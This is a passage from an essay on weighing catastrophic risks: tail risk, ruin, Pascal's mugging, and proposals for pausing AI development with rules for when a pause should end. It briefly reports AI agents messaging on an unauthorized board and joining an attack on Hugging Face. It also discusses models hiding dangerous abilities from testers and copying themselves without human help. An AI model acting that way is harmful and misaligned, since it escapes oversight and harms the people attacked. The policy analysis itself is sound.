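Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, makes this his main answer. He agrees that nobody would pay everything to avoid a catastrophe, and that economists can easily remove the infinity by trimming the tail or limiting the loss. But the result then depends on how they do this. He doesn't want to abandon cost-benefit analysis, but he thinks economists should present its results under many assumptions about extremes and admit that it can't give policymakers a firm answer.

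Pindyck also wants a limit on the value of an extra dollar, and he shows that where it is set can matter more than how fat the tail is. In his example, if the value stops rising once warming reaches 5 degrees, its average is 10.4 with the thin tail and 7.9 with the fat one, so the thin-tailed distribution justifies more protection. If it stops rising at 20 degrees, the averages are 13.0 and 20.8, so the fat-tailed one does. He concludes that a significant chance of catastrophe and a large enough benefit from averting it suffice to justify buying "climate insurance", even without a fat tail.

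Neither side has found a general answer. Nordhaus (2011) concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. This is less of a problem for most decisions because the possible loss is limited. A building code or a medicine, for example, can't destroy civilization. Where the loss has no such limit, people can at least use the calculation to find out what they disagree about, as they did with the inputs to Jones's model.

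The theorem is even less helpful for choosing between catastrophes. Weitzman lists about half a dozen others that might be as bad as extreme climate change, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. If willingness to pay is unbounded for each, the theorem can't be used to rank them. Pindyck makes the same point with finite numbers. A society might be willing to pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid any one of 12 catastrophes, but it couldn't pay that much for each of them, because the total would be 120 percent of GDP.

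When Weitzman does rank them, he uses likelihoods. He argues that a climate disaster in the next two centuries is about 10,000 times as likely as a collision with an asteroid of a size that hits once in 100 million years, though by his own figures it is closer to 5,000 times. He also worries less about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless mutations and wild plants would probably outcompete crops bred for human purposes.

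### Repeated chances of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make another argument against multiplying, aimed mainly at genetically modified crops, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They distinguish ordinary harm from ruin, which is total and irreversible. A gambler can keep playing after losing half his money, but not after losing all of it. They accept cost-benefit analysis for local harm that people can recover from. When humanity or the natural world could be ruined, they say the only acceptable strategy is to avoid that ruin, whatever that takes.

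One reason they give is that small risks add up. A civilization with a 1 percent risk of ruin every year has about a 63 percent chance of ruin within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), by the same arithmetic as for Clarke's rare events.

Each year's risk of ruin may look reasonable compared with that year's gains. But the same reasoning applies the next year, and a society that keeps accepting the risk will almost certainly be ruined in the end.

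Averages can hide this. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets all his money, each time with a 60 percent chance of doubling it and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Each bet raises his average wealth by 20 percent, so a planner who looked only at the average would recommend every bet. After ten bets, his average wealth is more than six times what he started with, but the chance that he has any money left is 0.6 percent.

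Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any real risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". How soon it becomes inevitable, however, depends on the yearly likelihood:

| Yearly risk of ruin | Risk over 100 years | Years until ruin is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | about 693,000 |

The risk also has to stay high. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth every year, the total never reaches 10 percent. A society might therefore reasonably accept a temporary risk that it would be foolish to run forever. The argument is a good reason to judge a policy by its total risk over time instead of one year at a time, but that total is itself a likelihood.

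Taleb and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite, and an infinite harm multiplied by any likelihood above zero outweighs every finite gain. Yet they also write that some risks are "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived natural variations for billions of years. That is sensible, but it excludes some possible ruins for being too unlikely, which is inconsistent with counting their harm as infinite.

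Taleb and colleagues do offer a way to decide which hazards need extreme precaution, which is to ask whether the harm could spread through a connected system, as a pandemic or financial crisis does. They apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops but leave nuclear energy to ordinary risk management, because they consider its possible harm limited. Weitzman was just as worried about unlikely catastrophes, but he thought modified crops were a lesser danger because of how likely disaster was. Taleb and colleagues set that likelihood aside once global harm is possible.

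Their test separates ruinous hazards from others, but it can't rank the ruinous ones. Suppose one hazard has a 1 percent yearly chance of ending civilization, another has a 0.1 percent chance, and society can eliminate only one. Both are infinitely bad, and if either continues, ruin will eventually come. But eliminating the first lowers the risk over a century from 67 to about 10 percent, while eliminating the second lowers it only to 63 percent. A planner who wants civilization to survive as long as possible should start with the first, and the only reason is that it is more likely.

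The same reasoning can also favor the technology it is supposed to stop. The economist Jayson Lusk replaced harm with benefit in a summary of the argument. In his version, the chance that someone creates a modified crop with enormous benefits is tiny on any given day but becomes large over enough time. Lusk (2014), in *GMOs and the precautionary principle*, agrees with another critic that Taleb's argument resembles an experiment without a control, because it assumes that using modified crops is riskier than not using them. Taleb could reply that a large benefit doesn't make up for extinction. But if a crop might prevent a civilization-ending famine, ruin is possible on both sides, as in Manson's example of a ban on greenhouse gases.

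### Pascal's mugging

Nordhaus's asteroid example closely resembles a case in a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger promises Blaise Pascal that, in exchange for his wallet, he will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet, so he hands it over. In an earlier version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the mugger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless the victim pays.

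The mugger can always name a bigger number. One answer is to believe him less the more he promises. If a promise ten times as large is a hundred times less believable, the expected gain shrinks as he raises his offer. Whether belief should fall that quickly is the same question as whether a tail is thin or fat, and a planner needs some reason to think it should. The standard objection to Pascal's original wager also helps a little, since someone else might punish people who pay muggers.

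These answers work against a particular mugger, but they leave open what to do when a tiny likelihood is well founded. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2024) shows that every way of judging such gambles has an unattractive feature. The problem is easiest to see in a chain of swaps. Suppose a government can save 1,000 lives for certain. It can swap this for a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000, then swap that for an about 98 percent chance of saving 100,000, and so on. Each swap multiplies the likelihood by 0.99 and the number of lives saved by ten, counting people not yet born. After 3,000 swaps, the government has given up 1,000 certain lives for a 1 in 12 trillion chance of saving an unimaginable number.

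Beckstead and Thomas call a government that accepts the whole chain "reckless". It consistently multiplies likelihood by value, but it will give up any certain good for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Faced with a vast possible loss, it would have no point at which to stop adding protection.

A government that refuses at some link in the chain is timid, because it turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slightly higher chance of failure. Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to stay at home without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery.

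The government could also say that each swap is an improvement but that the last gamble is worse than the first. This breaks the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The government may then have no best option. Someone could also charge it a small fee for each swap and another fee to return to the first gamble, then repeat the process.

Most practical proposals are versions of timidity. One is to ignore likelihoods below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. But an asteroid strike with a likelihood of 1 in 2 million a year has a likelihood of 1 in 20,000 a century, so whether the planner ignores it depends on the period they choose.

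Another proposal is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, as Weitzman and Pindyck do for money. Suppose saving 10 billion lives achieves half of the greatest possible value. A planner should then prefer saving them for certain over a 49 percent chance of saving any larger number, even a trillion trillion. This may be acceptable, but someone has to choose the limit, and the planner's choices will depend on it.

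The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, by pointing out the problems with rejecting it. Some people who reject it have to treat two almost identical likelihoods very differently. Others have to let events they can't affect influence their choices. If the total value of the world has a limit, for example, the value of saving one more life may depend on how much good there was in ancient Egypt. A planner might then need to study Egyptian history before deciding whether to strengthen a dam. Many people would still find this strange result easier to accept than giving the mugger the city's budget.

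Few disputes about real catastrophes involve odds as small as the mugger's. A threat with a 1 percent chance of occurring each decade can justify a large budget without any unusual theory. The problem arises in practice when someone multiplies even modest risks by the number of people who might ever live.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments shouldn't act on the claim that preventing future generations from existing would be an overwhelming moral loss. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives, and a government valued each at $7 million without discounting. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in a million would then be worth $70 trillion, more than twice the yearly output of the United States.

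A government that followed this argument might build isolated, self-sustaining colonies underground. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even very small risks. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject such a government and that it would be wrong to impose these policies on them.

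Their alternative counts only the people governments already count. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one within a century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. Together that is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. An American's risk of dying this way in the next decade is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

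They propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

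The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. They think it would, and give 0.5 percentage points as their better estimate, but they admit they haven't fully defended even the lower figure. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, and whether it does so is much easier to argue about than the value of all future generations.

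The same calculation limits how much the United States should spend alone. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth only $646 billion to Americans, which wouldn't justify a cost of $1 trillion. Spending that much might still be worthwhile if several countries shared the cost, since their citizens would be safer too.

The limit also tightens as governments do more. In one of their examples, an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion people and each measure cost $2 trillion, whichever measure was adopted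 first would be worth about $3.2 trillion to Americans and the other about $1.6 trillion, so the government should buy only one.

Shulman and Thornley use these diminishing returns to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy devoted to future generations. Their argument depends on a judgment about which measures exist, and it would be weaker if there were a very effective but very expensive measure. Their calculation also uses a finite value of life, so Weitzman could object that the answer still depends on that limit. But they base their figure on what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, so for present people it has a firmer basis than any guess at the value of civilization.

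They would also let the government spend on future people as much as citizens are willing to give for that purpose. Refuges that would help a few survivors rebuild civilization save too few present lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Anyone who wants it to spend more would have to persuade other citizens to pay more.

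## Calls to pause AI, and what would end a pause

Shulman and Thornley's package would let AI companies keep building more powerful systems. Many people want the companies to stop, for a while or for good. The longer they stop, the longer people go without whatever benefits the technology would have brought. A stopping rule for a pause is therefore a rule for when development should start again.

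### Five proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. The signatories asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 the institute published a statement whose signatories want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task.

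The campaign group PauseAI, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, rejects the six-month limit and asks for a pause of "indeterminate length". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose an international treaty against building superintelligence, with no end date. The most recent of the five calls is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought to the US Congress in September 2026. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they describe it as a ban on superintelligence plus a pause in advanced AI development.

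| Proposal | Main reason | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Severity: losing control of civilization | At least six months, for writing shared safety rules |
| PauseAI | High stakes, and a likelihood "already large enough" | Broad consensus on safety, and provably safe AI |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Severity: harms up to human extinction | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
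| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Extinction is likely | No expiry date |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Severity: loss of human control | Nothing |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | The same | A new federal agency with rules and model reviews |

The signatories of the 2023 letter came close to stating a stopping rule. They wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system's risks were manageable, and more confident the larger its possible effects. Comparing expected losses would lead to a similar requirement. But the signatories didn't specify how confident developers should be for any system, and the laboratories did not pause.

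PauseAI accepts that people must "balance the risks with the costs of pausing". It thinks the chance of catastrophe is already high enough to justify a pause, but it gives no figure, so nobody can tell how far the chance would have to fall before a pause was no longer justified. The group also follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act as if an uncertain deadline were the earliest one possible, which is maximin applied to time. If dangerous AI might arrive in 2 to 20 years, the advice is to prepare for 2, whether the chance of it arriving that soon is 60 percent or 1 percent.

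PauseAI's proposed pause would cover large general models, including any that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. Many models on sale today are already far more capable than GPT-4, so the pause would now stop the next version of ordinary products.

The two conditions in the 2025 statement, scientific consensus and public support, are easier to check than proof of safety because surveys can measure them. Scientists would still have to agree on what "safely" means. Some might call a system safe if its chance of causing a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, while others might require 1 in a million.

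A treaty of unlimited duration need not be permanent. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground, for example, is of unlimited duration, but its members can amend it or withdraw. Such a treaty stays in force until governments decide otherwise, so they need a separate criterion for that decision.

The pause in the American bill might be fairly short, because its end depends on how quickly officials can set up an agency and write rules, not on how dangerous AI is. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. The agency would have to decide how much risk to accept, and the only guidance in the sponsors' summary is the phrase "safe and secure".

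The ban is permanent and broad. In the summary, superintelligence includes any system that can match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say current models already do. If regulators agreed, the permanent ban would cover systems that the temporary pause seems meant for.

### "It could" and "it probably will"

Supporters of a pause often fail to distinguish two arguments for stopping. One is that AI could kill everyone, which leaves out how likely that is, and the other is that it probably will.

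Both arguments have supporters among the bill's backers. Sanders asked in an interview whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But whether such a gamble is worth taking may depend on the odds, so he needs an estimate of them to support his conclusion. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, gave one when he called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

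Sanders also cited evidence in a post on September 3, 2026, quoting messages that AI agents had sent one another during an incident at OpenAI in July. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages in a week on an unauthorized message board, and around 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI systems, but it is much weaker evidence that such a loss of control would kill everyone.

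Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, argue from likelihood at length in *The Problem*. They believe that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction." They expect AI to go well beyond human ability, and think it very likely that a superintelligent system would pursue goals and that the goals would be wrong. The complaint that worst-case thinkers ignore likelihood doesn't apply here. An opponent has to show that one of the steps is wrong, or less likely than the group thinks.

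Their claim also suggests when a pause could end, because it concerns superintelligence built with current methods. If the methods became good enough, the claim would no longer apply. How good they would have to be depends on how much risk of extinction people would accept.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates a chance of about 50 percent that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and thinks the time to pause is now. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and uses it partly to show that experts still disagree about fundamental questions. Sunstein, who saw no basis for such figures, would probably object.

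But Irving's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. Even 10 percent is about four times the likelihood at which spending on safety becomes worthwhile in Jones's model, once its units are made consistent. A larger gap in the argument is that a 50 percent risk justifies a pause only if pausing would lower it.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, although he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This figure depends only on the change in probability, so it is the same whether the risk starts at 5 percent or 50.

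A pause is harder to justify than research, because a delay may lead to deaths that safe superintelligence would have prevented. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) weighs those deaths against the reduction in risk from AI. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes only for himself.) About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today when it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

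People who care most about the survival of civilization should instead use the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys it during the delay. Carlsmith puts this at 0.1 percent a year. He concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of AI risk. He thinks safety researchers could easily reduce risk by that much each year for several years, though maybe not for decades. Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today, generally favors shorter delays.

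This comparison gives a stopping rule. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent when a pause begins. Research in the first year lowers it by 4 percentage points, and each later year achieves half as much as the year before:

| Year of the pause | Percentage points removed | Risk left | Worthwhile at 0.75 points a year? | Worthwhile at 0.1 points a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16% | Yes | Yes |
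| 2 | 2 | 14% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 13% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.25 | 12.3% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 0.13 | 12.1% | No | Yes |
| 7 | 0.06 | 12.1% | No | No |

The pause should end after three years by the stricter standard and after six by the other. In both cases the remaining risk is above 12 percent. Few people would be comfortable restarting at that level, and someone who considered only severity would keep waiting, but in this example more waiting would achieve almost nothing.

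A low risk limits how long a pause can be justified. A 1 percent risk can fall by at most 1 percentage point, so even if research eliminated it, the stricter standard would justify no more than one year of delay, and the other no more than ten. Carlsmith complains that some advocates talk as if restraint would be worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent or less, without considering how fast safety research is progressing.

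A pause is easier to justify when AI is more likely to kill everyone. If Irving is right that the chance is 50 percent, a person who dies during a year's delay would, without the delay, have been as likely to be killed by AI later as to be saved by safe superintelligence. The yearly reduction in risk that makes a delay worthwhile for people alive today then falls from 0.75 to about 0.4 percentage points.

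### Whether a temporary pause would end

These calculations assume that someone will lift the pause once it stops being worthwhile. Critics think governments would extend it by default, especially if developers first had to prove that their systems were safe. A major fear about advanced AI is that a system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Unless researchers learn to read those intentions reliably from a system's inner workings, nobody could give a strict proof of safety in six months, and perhaps not in decades.

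The critics' favorite example is nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut down the country's oldest reactors for what it said would be three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The example is somewhat weaker than it looks, because an earlier government had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and the accident mostly led Germany to return to that policy.

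Other temporary halts have ended. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed work after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed on stricter containment for experiments they thought riskier. They could meet that condition because it did not require proof that the experiments were harmless.

PauseAI takes the danger of an endless pause seriously, citing Bostrom's worry that all AI development could become taboo and that people might face other catastrophes AI could have helped them avoid. It proposes stating clearly when development should resume. That is sensible, but a clear condition prevents an endless pause only if someone can meet it. The group's two conditions also differ, because scientists might broadly agree that a system was safe enough while also agreeing that nobody could prove it.

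Consensus could also take a long time. Irving expects the deepest disagreements about AI to last until it is too late to change course. A pause would give researchers more time to settle these disagreements but might deprive them of the evidence they need, since some questions about very capable systems may be hard to answer without building one. PauseAI partly allows for this by proposing that regulators approve particular training runs whose safety they can assure.

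Carlsmith thinks that demands for formal proof or very thorough consensus "can lead us astray", because other dangers continue during the delay. He wants governments to keep weighing the benefits of another year of delay against its downsides.

### "Pause to do what?"

In a September 3 post, Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the OpenAI incident. According to Tech Times UK, Patel replied by asking "Pause to do what?" and said he thought pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover.

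If Patel is right, people who want a pause because AI could take over have to ask whether pausing makes that more or less likely. One of his reasons is that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a pause. PauseAI calculates that if the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it will be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times as great after twenty. Developers could then advance suddenly when the pause ended. PauseAI would therefore pause hardware improvements as well, which would make the pause more expensive and harder to enforce.

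Patel would support some pauses. AI systems may soon do much of the work of designing their successors, which could speed up progress enormously. He would support a pause to make sure that the systems about to start this work are well monitored, share their makers' aims and can pass those aims on to the next generation. Developers could restart once they had made sure of this, which gives a rough rule for ending the pause, but he would still need to decide how reliable the monitoring and alignment had to be.

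Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave a more practical answer at a New York Times conference in November. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that he wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Narrow systems, such as DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold, would be exempt, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models. During the pause, they could make those models more reliable and secure, and help protect critical infrastructure.

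The exemptions reduce the downsides of a pause, so a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify it. But the work of making software more secure never ends, so Hendrycks would need to specify a level of security or reliability at which the large training runs could resume.

### What enforcement would take

On the same panel, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much surveillance a ban would need depends on how long it lasts.

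Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that use a great deal of power. Governments could therefore watch the chips and buildings without watching everyone. The difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount required halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leading developers stopped and a secret project kept improving at that pace, this is how long it would take to catch up:

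| Secret project's share of the leaders' computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Progress might slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on AI and they would have less computing power, or it might speed up if AI systems did more of the research. Carlsmith's best guess is that a large group of countries could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling chips and data centers. They would probably have to control research itself to keep a pause going for decades. He finds the surveillance this would require much scarier than data center inspections.

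The objection that enforcing a pause would require intrusive surveillance is strongest against pauses with no attainable end. A ban that waits for proof of safety may have to last for decades, and its enforcement would become more intrusive as building a dangerous system took less computing power.

Critics also say that one country's pause would only let a rival win the race. Carlsmith answers with an example in which the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, racing too can lower the risk from 60 to 50 percent. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent. Each country therefore has a good reason to hold back as long as it believes the other will.

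Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in one project or country, or let authoritarian states catch up with democratic ones. PauseAI concedes that the wrong kind of pause might be worse than none, for example a national pause that let a more dangerous actor develop powerful AI first. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but would not delay the domestic pause until any were reached.

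### Stopping too much and stopping too little

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks people around her worry far too much about stopping AI for too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She also thinks a halt in development would be unlikely to last an extremely long time. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who doesn't want her to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

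Her comparison of the stakes rests on severity, and it works better for a pause of a few years than for a permanent halt. Someone who values future generations highly might think that depriving them of all AI's benefits would be nearly as bad as extinction. The argument then depends on her claim that a permanent halt is unlikely. If the two outcomes were equally bad, a pause that lowered the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points would be worthwhile if it had a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent, but not if the chance were 10 percent.

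*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar argument, that people who stop too much have a thousand years to correct the mistake, whereas stopping too little kills everyone. But at Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 percent a year, some other catastrophe would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying civilization during those thousand years, compared with 1 percent over ten years.

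The difference between the two mistakes is therefore a good reason to start a pause when the risk is high, and to end it somewhat late rather than somewhat early. But we can't use that difference to work out what counts as late. Sunstein's willingness to forgive too many precautions had the same limitation.

### Pauses with a trigger

Some researchers would rather decide in advance what should start a pause. Regulators could test, for example, whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. If the model passed most of the test, its developer would have to stop making more capable models until the developer could show that this ability would not lead to disaster.

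A conditional pause of this kind causes little loss if the dangerous ability never appears. If there is a 30 percent chance that some model will trigger the pause, the expected loss is about 30 percent of the loss from pausing now for the same length of time. Researchers can also study more capable models before the pause begins, and politicians may find it easier to agree to stop something dangerous than to stop everything.

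The trigger brings in likelihood indirectly, because a model that can survive on its own is more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that can't. But testers might overlook a dangerous ability, or a model might hide it, and the pause would then start too late. PauseAI considers pausing too late the most likely failure. Regulators would still have to decide how much evidence was enough to end the pause.

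Instead of a single pause, Carlsmith would prefer that developers have to meet a safety standard at each new level of AI ability before going further. Regulators could adjust the standard as they learned more, or if secret projects began to catch up. Within one country, companies could submit evidence that they meet the standard to a regulator that builds no AI itself, much as aircraft makers do. The regulator would then decide whether they could continue.

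Rival countries may find it harder to approve a restart than to agree to stop. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international body might need to see its technical secrets. If some of the body's staff came from China or secretly worked for it, the United States would expect those secrets to leak, perhaps to the projects the agreement was meant to prevent. Governments could share their methods openly, but the leading country would then give up much of its advantage. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted inspection or more neutral reviewers might help, but he has no settled solution.

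Irving is more confident that governments should prepare to restrain AI, even if they don't restrain it yet. He calls this "building the brakes". They could start by learning to track chips and inspect data centers. Like the city's decision to study the marsh before building on it, this preparation gives up much less than a halt would and keeps the choice open. It helps only if clear evidence of danger arrives while there is still time to act, and Irving doubts that such evidence will come in time.

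## How long a pause should last when delay has a cost

Carlsmith tests a pause by comparing the risk that a year of delay removes with the deaths that occur during that year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models the same trade-off to calculate how long the pause should last. He counts only people alive today and asks which launch date would give them the most years of life.

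About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure disease and aging, so he rejects the common comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who is considering a risky operation. It may be wise for the patient to wait for a better surgeon, but they could die in the meantime.

### Launching now or never

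Bostrom begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. If it let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they would have about 1,400. Suppose launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

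which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If a successful launch would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit is 33 percent.

Someone who considered only how bad extinction is would refuse to launch at any of these risks. But the calculation is a poor guide to timing, because it leaves out the option of waiting. A 60 percent risk is acceptable by this calculation, yet launching would be foolish if another year of research could halve that risk.

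### When to stop waiting

To allow for waiting, let people die at a yearly rate m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. In Bostrom's model m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Safety research lowers the risk that a launch kills everyone, so that after t years it is

P = P₀ × e^(−rt)

where P₀ is the risk today and r is the rate of safety progress. A person's expected remaining years are then

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁

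The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Now suppose everyone waits a little longer. For each extra year of delay, a person gains a year of ordinary life, plus rP/m₁ years because the launch is safer. The person also loses m₀(1 − P)/m₁ years, because some people die before a launch that would have saved them. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains are larger, which works out to

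P > (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀)

The pause should end once the risk has fallen to the figure on the right, P*. The best wait is ln(P₀/P*)/r, or zero if the risk is already below P*. This agrees with the formula in Bostrom's appendix.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and r is 0.1, the pause should end when the risk reaches 19 percent, after about nine and a half years. If r is 1, it should end at 2.4 percent, after about three years. If r is 0.01, the threshold is 69 percent, so there should be no pause.

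Bostrom states safety progress as the percentage by which the risk falls each year (a 10 percent fall corresponds to an r of about 0.105). This table combines his waiting times with the threshold from the formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at or below | Wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
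| 10% | 19% | 0 | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects a misprint in Bostrom's table, which gives 14.3. A reader who reprogrammed the model reported the error in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula also gives 31.4.

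In every cell of the table, a failed launch kills everyone, but the best pause ranges from nothing to 31 years, depending on the starting risk and how fast research lowers it. The best pause is short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Making a large prize even larger barely changes how long the pause should last. If a successful launch gave people a million years of life instead of 1,400, the threshold at an r of 0.1 would rise only from 19.4 to 20 percent. People who die waiting and people who die in a failed launch miss the same prize, so a larger prize increases the loss in both cases. A small prize calls for a longer pause. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of the 40 they would have without it, the pause should continue until the risk fell to 6.7 percent, which would take 20 years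 from a start of 50 percent.

### A death rate that is too high

The model overstates how many people die during a short pause. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 percent, or about 200 million deaths a year, while Carlsmith used the actual rate of about 0.75 percent. Bostrom's rate is higher because he assumes that people face the same risk of death every year until the launch. Most people alive today, however, are fairly young and will die decades from now. His average of 40 remaining years of life is about right, but a decision about the next few years depends on how many people die in those years.

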